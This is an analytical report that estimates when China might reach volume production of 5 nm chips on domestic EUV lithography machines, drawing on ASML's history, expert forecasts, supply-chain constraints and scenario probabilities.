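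Corporate records support parts of the story. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. It has no website, and it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. The source said Aishengna has absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The machines are due to go to the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

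Reports differ on the number of machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered its first five by the end of July, while Reuters described the deliveries as still to come. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Since the two companies share staff and an address, the reports probably describe the same effort, and the higher count may include prototypes. If DIGITIMES is right, Aishengna met its plan for the year five months early, which would make 12 more plausible. Either number is small compared with the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML delivers in a typical year.

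The *Financial Times* compared the design of Yuliangsheng's machine to an ASML model from 2008, James reports. Nobody has published the machine's throughput or overlay, whereas ASML's best immersion machine exposes 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm. SMIC has used the Chinese machine with multipatterning to make 7 nm chips in tests, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, a Taiwanese summary of the same *Financial Times* report, but it may take years of validation and tuning to match the productivity of ASML's equivalent. Analysts at JP Morgan distinguish between making a handful of machines and making ones fit for high-volume manufacturing. SMIC still relies on ASML for production.

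The machines also contain foreign parts. James writes that many critical components come from Japan and that supply delays limited the 2026 plan to about five machines. Yuliangsheng's projection lenses reportedly come from ZEISS. ZEISS told the *Financial Times* that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and people in the industry suggested that the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. Huawei is investing in replacements. Its venture arm and a fund it backs have put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and the venture arm also backs RSLaser, a Beijing company developing DUV light sources.

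If China's best immersion machine still needs second-hand German lenses, that is a bad sign for EUV. China has worked on DUV for much longer, and DUV optics are easier to make than those for the EUV machine in Shenzhen. The comparison is imperfect because EUV optics are mirrors and a different institute makes them, but both kinds require extremely accurate surfaces and the instruments to measure them. The DUV programme should still help EUV. Its engineers learn to align layers, move wafers precisely and fix machines in a working fab, and a Chinese EUV fab would need immersion machines anyway for most of its layers.

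Sources disagree about which of the two programmes is called "Mount Everest". James uses the name for the immersion scanner at SMIC. TrendForce, summarising the *Financial Times*, says it is the internal code name for the EUV effort, citing people familiar with the matter. SiCarrier names its equipment after Chinese mountains, so the name would fit either project. It more likely belongs to the EUV project, because TrendForce's version has clearer sourcing.

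SMEE's most advanced machine in series production is older still, a dry DUV scanner (one with no water under the lens) for chips of the 90 nm class. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. James treats the contract as a useful indication of what SMEE can reliably make, and contract specifications are stronger evidence than marketing material.

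In November 2026 SMEE presented a new generation of dry machines for coarser layers. *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026) reports the company's claims that their quality is comparable to that of leading foreign models, that such machines have processed more than 10 million wafers, and that their effective productivity exceeds 92 percent, which presumably refers to uptime. Reaching that wafer total would not take many machines. One that exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs 92 percent of the time processes about 800,000 a year, so a dozen would reach 10 million in about a year. SMEE evidently has real customers, but for the kind of equipment that foreign companies mastered decades ago.

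### Beijing's money and targets

The Shenzhen prototype came out of a six-year drive for self-sufficiency in chips. State media say Ding Xuexiang runs the drive. Ding is a confidant of Xi Jinping and heads the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. One of Reuters' sources said the ultimate aim is to make advanced chips on machines built entirely in China, with the United States "100% kicked out" of the supply chain. That aim goes far beyond the 2028 target, which a machine full of salvaged ASML parts could meet.

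It is hard to tell how much Beijing is spending on EUV. CSIS cites an announcement of $43 billion for domestic EUV development. James reports that the government is redirecting its $47.5 billion third national semiconductor fund, Big Fund III, towards lithography and chip-design software. The two sums may overlap, and the second covers much more than EUV. ASML's history suggests that skilled people and time are harder to obtain than money. CSIS warns that Chinese state funding often leads to duplication and to projects that survive for political reasons after they have failed technically. The competing light sources could be an example of duplication, although funding more than one design also makes sense while nobody knows which will work. In DUV, Beijing has instead combined rival teams into one company, Aishengna.

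Beijing also creates demand. Since the end of 2025, it has required fabs that add capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. James cites figures from China's semiconductor industry association that put the domestic share of fab equipment purchases at 35 percent in 2025, above the 30 percent target, but at only 18 percent in lithography, mostly in tools for older chips and packaging. A fab could meet the quota with Chinese etching and deposition tools, where domestic suppliers are stronger, and keep buying its scanners from ASML, so the rule may not guarantee the new scanners a market, although James thinks it does.

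### How to read an announcement

Chinese companies, universities and local governments have good reasons to exaggerate their progress, because good news wins them recognition and funding from Beijing, according to CSIS. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thinks that some announcements aim to persuade Washington and its allies that export controls are futile. Ahn adds that the Korean company Esol could truthfully announce an EUV source that has printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial production.

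SMEE announced its 28 nm immersion scanner, the SSA/800, in 2023. State media reported that it had been developed successfully, but soon deleted the claim. James writes that no fab has ever deployed it. In 2026 SMEE said at a trade fair that its 28 nm immersion system was in the final stage of customer validation, according to a post on the Chinese financial site East Money, cited by TrendForce. So even by SMEE's account, the machine was not ready for production three years after it was announced. The deletion does not prove that the machine failed, since officials may have wanted to keep it quiet, but the announcement was not a good reason to date Chinese immersion lithography from 2023.

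An EUV rumour from March 2025 had even less evidence behind it. All About Industries traces it to two users of the social network X who posted the same photo, supposedly of an interferometer from a Huawei EUV machine. A scanner needs an interferometer to measure positions precisely, but it is a small part of the machine. One of the users claimed that Huawei was testing the machine in Dongguan, with trial production due in the third quarter of 2025 and mass production in 2026. The technology sites Wccftech and XFastest repeated the claim, and DIGITIMES's *China's EUV breakthrough* then cited them, so all three reports rest on a single source.

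The deadline for trial production has passed, and the one for mass production nearly has. No primary source ever confirmed the trial production, and nine months into the rumoured year of mass production, Yu said that China still relied on DUV. The rumour was partly right, because a Chinese EUV prototype did exist in March 2025, though in Shenzhen rather than Dongguan. Outsiders who dismissed the rumour and concluded that China had no machine were therefore mistaken too.

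Claims also become exaggerated as people repeat them. IT之家's *华为余承东：极紫外光刻（EUV）设备是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* quotes Yu as saying only that China relies on DUV. 聯合新聞網's *華為余承東證實 大陸正研發EUV曝光機*, which names IT之家 as its source, says China relies on DUV machines that are already fully domestic. This is false, because SMIC's production still depends on ASML. Anyone who believed the second version would conclude that export controls on DUV no longer mattered.

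Readers can assess a claim by finding its first source, working out which achievement it refers to, and looking for figures the announcement leaves out. For a light source, the missing figures are usually the power at the intermediate focus and how many months the source can sustain it. Langdao claims that 90 percent of its components are domestic, but it has not explained whether it counts parts or their value, and the other 10 percent could include the most difficult components.

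Customers' actions are better evidence than suppliers' announcements. For DUV, James suggests watching for production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published throughput and yield, and for deliveries close to the 20 machines planned for 2027. A repeat order from SMIC would also be informative, since a fab may test one machine to please the government but has less reason to buy ten that don't work. For EUV, James's marker is a first exposed wafer from the Shenzhen prototype before 2028. The team built the prototype in secret, and the Reuters report came about a year after it was completed, so the first wafer could go unreported for just as long.

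## Estimating the date from ASML's history and from expert judgement

Outsiders cannot see how fast the Shenzhen project is moving, so most forecasters start from how long the same work took ASML. That gives them a first estimate, or base rate, which they can adjust for differences between China's position and ASML's. The most detailed public analysis, published in June 2026 by AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate, forecasts volume production at 5 nm or below on Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. A bank, executives at ASML and ZEISS, and several analysts and academics have also given estimates, but most of those are for a different milestone.

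### Adding ASML's time to China's start

AI Futures Project uses two methods. The industry method measures how long the chip industry as a whole took to get from the start of commercial EUV development to volume production. That took 23 years, from 1997, when the EUV LLC consortium formed, to 2020, when TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV. China's start is harder to date. It could be 2015, when the government's Made in China 2025 plan set domestic EUV as a goal, or about 2021, when Huawei, newly cut off from TSMC, took a central role in Chinese chipmaking. Adding 23 years gives 2038 or about 2044.

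The product method estimates the date from the ASML machine that the Chinese prototype most resembles, regardless of when China started. AI Futures Project matches the prototype to the demo tools that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, and rejects the 2010 preproduction machine because the prototype relies mainly on foreign components. ASML's customers reached 5 nm production 14 years after the earliest demo tools and 12 years after the latest. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2039 or 2037 for China.

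The prototype also provides a check on the industry method. The industry took nine years to get from the consortium to the first demo tools. At that pace, a Chinese effort that began in 2015 would have had a comparable machine in 2024, and the Shenzhen team finished its prototype in early 2025. An effort that began in 2021 would not have had one until 2030. So either serious work began well before 2021, or China has since moved about twice as fast as the industry did. In either case, 2044 does not look likely unless the later stages go much worse than the early ones. With a 2015 start, the industry method gives 2038, in the middle of the product method's range.

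ASML's demo tools produced their first test chips in 2008. If the Chinese machine had reached that stage in 2025, it should have produced test chips almost at once, but it had made none by August 2026. The 2006 stage therefore fits better than the 2008 one, and it leads to an estimate of 2039.

### Immersion DUV as a test of the method

AI Futures Project used the same two methods to estimate when China might mass-produce 7 nm chips on Chinese immersion DUV machines. For the industry method, it used SMEE to represent China. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, 30 years after Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine and 27 years after ASML shipped its first commercial one. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032, and adding 27 to its first comparable machine in 2011 gives 2038. For the product method, AI Futures Project matched Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's 2007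 machines. ASML shipped a machine capable of 7 nm eight years after those, and TSMC began production three years later, which gives a range of 2033 to 2036.

About a month after AI Futures Project's forecast appeared, The Information reported that a Shanghai company had begun making immersion machines. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, presented this as a blow to the forecast. But the forecast was for large-scale manufacture of 7 nm chips, which comes much later than the first delivery of a machine. The article's title is also wrong, because the forecast's ranges begin in 2032 and the mid-2030s are in the middle of them. The headline of James's article on Aishengna errs in the other direction. It says the first viable Chinese scanner for 7 nm will be complete by 2038, which seems to turn the latest date in the forecast into a prediction.

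The deliveries are close to what the product method implies. ASML shipped the NXT:1950i, the first model of its main immersion line, two years after its 2007 machines, so a Chinese counterpart would be due in 2027. Aishengna's production plans for 2026 and 2027 put China on schedule or a year ahead. A one-year lead would move 7 nm volume production to between 2032 and 2035. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes the start of production as a move towards limited commercial deployment.

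SMIC's 7 nm tests on a Chinese machine are a reason to lean towards the early end, but Chinese insiders don't seem to expect much more than that soon. AI Futures Project notes that when a group of academics and chip executives suggested goals for the years to 2030, they proposed only to build a fully domestic 7 nm line and begin trial operation.

A better test is whether the industry method would have predicted the date of China's first immersion machine. ASML shipped its first in 2004, 16 years after Nikon's research machine and 13 years after ASML's own first DUV machine. Adding those gaps to SMEE's dates gives 2018 and 2024. But SMIC was still testing a prototype in 2025, and the first production machines were due in 2026, so China has been between one and eight years slower than the method predicts. This must be partly because Chinese fabs could buy better immersion machines from ASML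 and had little use for a domestic one. They have never been able to buy EUV machines, so the delay may not recur.

### Weak points of the forecast

AI Futures Project acknowledges that ASML is the only precedent for success, since Nikon and Canon both gave up. ASML's history can therefore help us estimate how long a successful effort takes, but it is little help in estimating how likely an effort is to succeed. One reader objected in a comment on the forecast that its latest date should be "never".

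The possibility of failure makes the median date later. Suppose there is a one in five chance that China never reaches volume production. The median is then the year by which 62.5 percent of successful efforts would have finished (0.5 ÷ 0.8), rather than half of them. If the dates are widely spread, that could be several years later. One in five may be too high, because Beijing is less likely to give up than two companies that had to answer to shareholders, but the chance of failure should not be set at zero.

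The start dates are also debatable. ASML's development could be counted from the first EUV images in 1986 or from the company's prototype team in 2001. With China's start fixed at 2015, counting from 1986 gives 2049 and counting from 2001 gives 2034. It is hard to say which of these events best corresponds to Made in China 2025, a plan that set a goal without building anything.

The other end has a similar problem. For the earliest immersion date under the product method, AI Futures Project counts the years until ASML shipped a capable machine, but for EUV it always counts until chips were in volume production. Treating EUV the same way would mean counting to the NXE:3400B of 2017, nine to 11 years after the demo tools, which gives a date of 2034 to 2036. Shipping a machine is not yet volume production, but if a subsidised Chinese fab starts on slow machines, China could reach volume production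 a few years before 2037 even with engineers no faster than ASML's.

The forecast also lacks probabilities. AI Futures Project takes the midpoint of each range as the median, which gives 2041 for the industry method and 2038 for the product method, and it calls the late 2030s an anchor for further adjustment. But the ends of the ranges come from different assumptions about dates, and nobody has estimated how likely the true date is to fall between them. The product method's range is only two years wide because it reflects only one uncertainty, which demo tool the prototype resembles. The method assumes that China will need exactly as long as ASML did. If China instead needed between 0.7 and 1.5 times ASML's 13 years (invented factors, but not extreme ones), the range would run from 2034 to 2044. Policy planners need to know the chance of a date as early as 2031, which they can't work out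 from the midpoint of a narrow range.

### What analysts, executives and academics expect

The Swiss bank UBS reached a similar answer from Chinese patents on light sources and laser subsystems. In September 2026 its analysts, led by Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, judged China to be about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines.

Accounts of the resulting forecast differ. TNW's headline, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, would rule out only the years to 2030, but the article says "within a decade", which means until 2036. The longer period is correct. Bloomberg broke the story, and its article by Kyriasoglou and Engle, *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*, gives UBS's view as "likely at least a decade away". Lianhe Zaobao's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术*, which also draws on Bloomberg, says "within the next ten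 years". It adds that UBS was forecasting when a viable alternative to ASML's EUV technology would arrive, which confirms that the bank did not mean a prototype.

The main advantage of UBS's method is that outsiders can study patents without having to trust an announcement. But patents on light sources and lasers don't measure progress in optics, apparently the prototype's worst problem, and a secret project may not patent its best work. The match to 2004 also looks too early, because ASML had not shipped a demo tool by then, whereas China has had a prototype for almost two years. UBS's comparison puts China 22 years behind ASML, compared with 17 to 19 years in the product method.

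UBS recommends ASML's shares, with a price target of €1,600 according to *Are ASML capacity fears overdone?*, so it has a stake in the company's reputation. But UBS's clients would lose money if the bank overlooked a serious Chinese competitor.

Kyriasoglou and Engle report that Frank Rohmund, who runs ZEISS's semiconductor division, said in the same week that 15 years was a "reasonable assumption" for China to develop EUV machines, which would mean 2041. He added that China's progress is hard to quantify. Few people know better than Rohmund how hard the mirrors are to make, but ZEISS is their only supplier, and he was also arguing against wider export controls, which he said speed up innovation in China.

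ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has been vaguer. In July 2024 he expected China to struggle to recreate EUV machines, according to Fortune (2024). BNN Bloomberg's *ASML Chief Sees US Pressure Building for More China Restrictions* (2024) reports that he said that October that existing restrictions put China "10 to 15 years behind" in advanced chips. He gave the same figure on a podcast in November 2026, according to ifeng's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026).

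Fouquet's figure should have fallen by two years if he had been counting down to a date, so it is better understood as a gap. He may mean that China reaches each stage 10 to 15 years after the leaders, in which case it would match their 2020 production of 5 nm chips between 2030 and 2035. But SMIC already makes 7 nm chips, which TSMC first made only eight years ago, so a constant lag of that length doesn't fit. He may instead mean that China needs another 10 to 15 years to catch up, which would be 2036 to 2041. Volume production could come sooner on this reading, because making 5 nm chips with EUV is easier than catching up with today's leaders.

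ASML benefits from a belief that China is far behind, because it reassures shareholders and makes further controls seem unnecessary. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* reports that the company expects about 20 percent of its 2026 system revenue to come from China. It also reports that Fouquet said on the October 2026 earnings call that people had been discussing a Chinese competitor for 25 years and that the likelihood of a major one was still "pretty low". ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters the same day that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. Both statements can be true, since Fouquet allows that restrictions increase China's motivation, but both also help ASML keep selling there. Fouquet's predecessor,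 Peter Wennink, has acknowledged lobbying Western governments against tight restrictions, according to Fortune.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who sells research and has no obvious reason to prefer a particular date, expects China to have "pre-commercial" EUV machines and fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030. ASML's pre-commercial stage ran from 14 years to one year before 5 nm production, so the EUV prediction is compatible with volume production at any time from 2031 to 2044.

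In South Korea, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University told The Korea Herald that China could demonstrate a single EUV system but was unlikely to develop one fit for high-volume manufacturing "within the next decade". The newspaper's opening sentence changes this to "within this decade", the same error as in TNW's headline. Ahn Jin-ho points to Nikon and Canon, which dominated lithography but failed at EUV. Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association said only that Chinese success "won't happen overnight". The association's members compete with Chinese chipmakers and have ordered EUV machines worth trillions of won, so they have an interest in keeping their lead. Ahn Jin-ho is an academic and has a less direct stake.

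The more optimistic commentators in China rarely give a date for EUV. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times that Chinese lithography equipment would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. He did not say which kind of equipment, so better DUV machines alone would fulfil the prediction.

### From one table to three scenarios

The table converts each estimate to a date for volume production at 5 nm or below on Chinese machines. If an estimate was for an earlier milestone, the table adds the time ASML and its customers took to get from that milestone to 5 nm production in 2020. It includes two dates for first working chips: Beijing's reported target and the date that people close to the project gave Reuters.

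| Estimate | What it dates | Years added | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, product method | Volume production | None | 2037 to 2039 |
| AI Futures Project, industry method | Volume production | None | 2038 to 2044 |
| UBS, forecast | Viable alternative to ASML's EUV, at least a decade away | None | 2036 or later |
| UBS, patents | China in 2026 at ASML's 2004 stage | 16 | 2042 |
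| Rohmund (ZEISS) | EUV machines developed in 15 years | 0 to 3 | 2041 to 2044 |
| Fouquet (ASML) | Gap of 10 to 15 years in advanced chips | Depends on the reading | 2030 to 2041 |
| Patel (SemiAnalysis) | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 | 1 to 14 | 2031 to 2044 |
| Ahn Jin-ho (Hanyang) | High-volume machine, unlikely within a decade | None | 2036 or later |
| People close to the project | First working chips in 2030 | 12 | 2042 |
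| Beijing's target | First working chips in 2028 | 12 | 2040 |

Most of these dates fall between 2036 and 2044, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of them share a source. Both of AI Futures Project's methods, UBS's patent comparison and most of the conversions use ASML's history, so if China moves at a different pace from ASML, they will all be wrong in the same direction. Rohmund and Fouquet work for companies in the same supply chain and may be repeating the same rule of thumb. If China needed only half as long as ASML to get from first working chips to volume production, the insiders' date would become 2036 and Beijing's 2034.

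ASML's pace also gives a natural way to divide the possible dates into scenarios, counting from the prototype of early 2025:

- **Early: volume production by the end of 2031.** China takes less than seven years, about half of ASML's 12 to 14. If it gets its first working chips in 2028, as Beijing wants, it then has three years to reach volume production, where ASML and its customers took 12.
- **Middle: 2032 to 2036.** China beats ASML's time without halving it. It could do this through faster engineering, or by starting volume production on machines that ASML's customers would have rejected as too slow.
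- **Late: 2037 or later, or never.** China takes at least as long as ASML did, or fails as Nikon and Canon did.

UBS and Ahn Jin-ho both say "unlikely within a decade", and a decade from now is almost exactly the boundary between the middle and late scenarios. Neither gave a probability, and "unlikely" could mean a 10 percent chance or a 40 percent chance.

Before adjusting for the ways China differs from ASML, a reasonable starting point is 5 percent for the early scenario, 25 percent for the middle one and 70 percent for the late one, including about 10 percentage points for China never building the machines. These numbers are a judgement, and 35 percent for the middle scenario would also be defensible. A high probability for the early scenario would be harder to defend, although some of the Metaculus forecasters may have had one in mind.

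## Revising the estimate as arguments and evidence come in

The starting estimate assumes that China will move at about ASML's pace. There are good reasons to expect it to go faster or slower, but the estimate already allows for some of them. The product method counts from the prototype of early 2025, so any time the Shenzhen team saved before then, including much of what it gained by hiring ASML's engineers, has already brought the date forward. Only time saved since the prototype justifies moving the date further forward. The estimate also allows for failure, so it already partly accounts for what happened to Nikon and Canon.

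### Reasons to expect an earlier date

Chinese engineers know that EUV lithography works, which its inventors had to prove. VerWey recounts that when Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first EUV images in Japan in 1986, the audience seemed unwilling to believe them. The same year, reviewers of an American proposal wrote that chips would never need features as small as 100 nm. IBM and the Japanese company NTT spent years on a rival X-ray method that both later abandoned. AI Futures Project points out that ASML tried making its plasma from liquid xenon before it turned to tin. Much of this history is in published papers, conference proceedings and patents, so a newcomer can look up what failed.

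Many of these detours came before ASML's demo tools of 2006 to 2008, the starting point for the product method, so the detours ASML could have skipped after that matter more. Light-source figures collected by Tom's Hardware suggest that the industry's move from electric discharges to lasers may have been one. ASML's demo equipment had about 10 watts at the intermediate focus in 2007. In 2012, after five years of that transition, early preproduction machines with Cymer's laser source still exposed wafers at no more than 11 watts. Power then rose much faster, to about 40 watts in 2013 and 250 watts in 2018 or 2019.

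A team that used lasers from the start might avoid the five flat years, which would move the product method's estimate from 2039 to 2034. Five years is probably the most anyone should subtract because the path is known. Tom's Hardware warns that the historical figures come from different measurement conditions, and ASML was presumably improving the rest of the machine while it waited for a better source. High power is also easier to reach than to sustain. Gigaphoton, a Japanese maker of light sources, demonstrated 43 watts in early 2014 and 118 watts late that year, but the second result came from a ten-minute test.

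Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that a good Chinese light source is technically feasible and "just a question of timeline".

Recruits bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which adjustment fixes which fault. China's chip industry has benefited from this before. Liang Mong Song left TSMC and Samsung for SMIC, and AI Futures Project credits Liang and the accompanying engineers with making SMIC a global company. Two current ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. ASML can do little about people who have left, because European privacy laws limit how it can track them and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China.

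Theft could supply designs as well. AI Futures Project writes that China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times, and that ASML reported more frequent attacks in 2023. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. According to court documents cited by Reuters, the engineer filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing with government support.

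ASML buys most of the machine from suppliers, so its former staff and files can't provide everything needed to copy it. The worst problem with China's prototype seems to be its optics, and the people who know how to make the mirrors are at ZEISS. Evidence that China had recruited a team from ZEISS would be a better reason to move the date than another hire from ASML.

Salvaged parts let the Shenzhen team practise assembling and running a whole machine while Chinese suppliers are still learning to make its components. The team has to rely on second-hand markets because ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, and ASML owns 24.9 percent of the ZEISS subsidiary that makes the optics. Some of the time saved by working in parallel will be lost later, because the engineers will have to retune the machine whenever a Chinese part replaces an ASML one.

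ASML was slowed by suppliers who wouldn't invest without a business case. State money removes that problem in China, where suppliers know that Beijing wants the machine and will probably find buyers for it. AI Futures Project thinks Chinese fabs could want more than 100 machines a year, whereas ASML's first EUV customers, who mainly made phone chips, bought tens a year.

But the money does not always reach the weakest part of the supply chain. Shanghai Sinyang, a materials company, has worked on photoresist since about 2016, according to Toyo Keizai's *フォトレジストに露光装置* (2026). In 2025 it received 11 million yuan ($1.6 million) in government subsidies for photoresist, which is tiny compared with the tens of billions in the national chip fund. Its resist sales are modest and are for an older kind of DUV machine. Beijing also has many companies to support. More than 180 in China work on fab equipment,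 according to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026), and the heads of several leading firms call the country's chip industry "small, fragmented and weak".

### What AI can speed up

ASML developed EUV without modern AI, so its history doesn't show how much AI will help China. AI Futures Project lists several ways AI could help. Coding agents can help write and correct the millions of lines of code that EUV machines run on. Better simulations could replace some experiments, automated laboratories could run the rest faster, and AI systems could learn more from each result.

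Most of the 2026 research on AI in hardware engineering is about designing chips, not building the machines that print them. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026) introduced Phoenix-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix faults in circuit designs. Agents made for software did not perform well. The paper's explanation is that a program runs one step at a time, whereas all the parts of a circuit operate at once. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 tasks in physical design, the stage at which engineers decide where a chip's components and wires go. The models were much better at understanding the concepts than at doing the work with real design software.

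Both papers appeared in the first half of 2026, and newer models are probably better. But the weakness that *PDAGENT-BENCH* found seems likely to be worse for lithography, where carrying out the work requires operating lasers and vacuum chambers as well as software.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Liparulo and Pierri (2026) note in *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* that hardware companies often cannot send confidential specifications to a model another company hosts. They therefore tested seven open-source models that a company can run on its own computers. The Shenzhen project could do the same, but it hides its teams' work from one another, and an AI system that sees only one team's data can't help much with making the machine's parts work together.

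The machine's control software is probably where AI helps soonest, because it is code and former ASML engineers know what it has to do. Other steps depend on physical trials:

- ZEISS needs months to produce a mirror, and nobody knows how well one performs until it exists.
- A collector that should last a year takes about a year to test, unless engineers find a trustworthy way to age it faster.
- Chemists have to expose a new resist to EUV light to learn how it behaves.
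- A fab has to run a new tool for a long time before relying on it. For etching and deposition tools this usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking tools*.

At ASML's pace, about 12 years of work remain before volume production begins in 2039. If, purely for illustration, software, simulation and design take up 30 percent of that time and AI makes them five times faster, the remaining work takes 9.1 years (12 × (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 5)) and volume production begins in 2036. Even if those tasks took no time, volume production would begin only in 2035. Either saving would be smaller if engineers already do these tasks while they wait for physical trials.

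To reach volume production by the end of 2031, China would have to finish in five years, so AI would have to shorten the physical work too, mainly by helping engineers reach a working design in fewer trials. Nobody has shown that AI can do this for lithography, but it is improving so quickly that ruling this out over five years would be rash. AI is the best reason to give the early scenario more than 5 percent.

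### Reasons to expect a later date

ZEISS and TRUMPF were world leaders in optics and lasers before they worked on EUV. Many Chinese suppliers grew out of university and state research and have much less experience making such products commercially. AI Futures Project argues that a lag in one important component could hold back a fully Chinese machine. Volume production as defined here allows some foreign parts, but China cannot equip a fab with salvaged mirrors, so it will have to make at least the optics itself. That need is the strongest argument for a late date, because more money or better software would not quickly make up for decades of experience in polishing and coating.

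A toolmaker also needs a fab that will run its unfinished machines, since many faults appear only on real wafers. The TSMC director responsible for EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team". Chinese fabs have been much less willing to work this way with domestic toolmakers. SMEE has sold almost none of its 90 nm machines, and in 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic scanner in its fab. Fabs were still reluctant in May 2026, when Richard Chang, who founded SMIC, and Gerald Yin, who heads the toolmaker AMEC, asked them on state television to give Chinese tools more trials. Chang suggested starting with batches of up to 100 wafers to limit the risk.

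This reluctance should matter less for EUV. A fab that tests a Chinese DUV scanner could often use a better one from ASML, but it can't get a foreign EUV machine. Its alternative to a Chinese one is multipatterning on the immersion machines it already owns. The worse multipatterning works below 7 nm, the more a fab gains from using even a poor EUV machine.

Inexperience may be a bigger problem than unwillingness. SMIC is much smaller than TSMC, with revenue of $8 billion in 2024 compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025. AI Futures Project suggests that engineers at a less experienced fab may struggle to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a bad wafer. If the fab's yields are already low, they also have fewer good wafers to learn from. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC lost yield in 2025 because of problems maintaining and validating equipment. Some of its foreign tools reportedly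 stand idle for lack of spare parts and service.

Making chips with EUV also requires advanced tools for the other production steps, and export controls cover many of them. An EUV machine may print a perfect 5 nm pattern that the fab then etches badly or cannot measure. Domestic suppliers had more than 40 percent of the Chinese market in etching and in thin-film deposition in 2025, but 25 percent in metrology (measuring what is on the wafer), according to James. Tom's Hardware cites a different data provider that puts deposition at 20 to 30 percent, so these shares are approximate. The shares also include many tools for older chips.

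Etching is the least worrying of these. CSET found that Chinese companies raised their share of the dry etching market by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024. AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers running on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). AMEC also says TSMC's supply chain uses its etching technology down to 3 nm, though TSMC has not confirmed the extent. If AMEC's claim is true, China already has some of the etching tools that a 5 nm process needs. Metrology is a more serious gap because engineers need accurate measurements to correct errors.

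China's dependence on foreign photoresist gives Japan a way to delay it. Chinese suppliers met only about 3 percent of domestic demand in 2025 even for DUV resist one generation older than the kind used with 193 nm light, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*. About a year ago, Japan began to license exports of advanced resists, including EUV resist, case by case, and extended the review period from 30 to 90 days. A Chinese fab could still start volume production with Japanese resist if Japan kept granting licences. Resist is therefore a reason to move the estimate later only to the extent that Japan would refuse licences or that China would take longer to develop its own resist than to develop the machine.

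A 10 to 20 percent chance that China never succeeds seems reasonable, compared with 10 percent in the starting estimate. Of the three established lithography companies that tried EUV, only ASML succeeded. That record alone would imply a two in three chance of failure for China. But Nikon and Canon were competing with ASML for the same few customers, so each had less reason to continue once ASML was ahead. The Shenzhen team does not compete with ASML for EUV orders in China as long as the export ban lasts.

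### How far to move the estimate

These arguments support the middle scenario more than the early one. The date could move up to between 2034 and 2036 if China avoided ASML's years of slow progress on the light source, or if AI saved a lot of time. Volume production by 2031 would require several such time savings at once, and Chinese optics, metrology and fabs would all have to keep up.

A shift of up to 20 percentage points from the late scenario, divided equally between the other two, would be reasonable. The full shift would give 15 percent for the early scenario, 35 percent for the middle one and 50 percent for the late one. Anyone who thinks weak suppliers will cancel out most of the advantages would have reason to stay closer to the original 5, 25 and 70 percent.

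### Which signals deserve the most weight

A signal is informative if it is much more likely in one scenario than in another. Wafers exposed by a Chinese EUV machine in a production fab would be the most informative signal, because a fab gives up space and engineers only for a machine it expects to use. AI Futures Project likewise thinks the best indicator is what chipmakers and the officials who direct them do.

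This signal also has a rough deadline. In The Korea Herald's *China’s homegrown DUV jolts chip industry, but yield test looms*, Shim Dae-yong, a former vice president of the Korean memory maker SK hynix, says the company needed two to three years to get meaningful yields from ASML's immersion machines. A new Chinese EUV machine is unlikely to get there sooner. It would have to be in a fab by the end of 2029 for the early scenario, volume production by the end of 2031, and by the end of 2034 for the middle scenario. If 2029 passes without any sign of such a machine in a fab, the early scenario becomes very unlikely.

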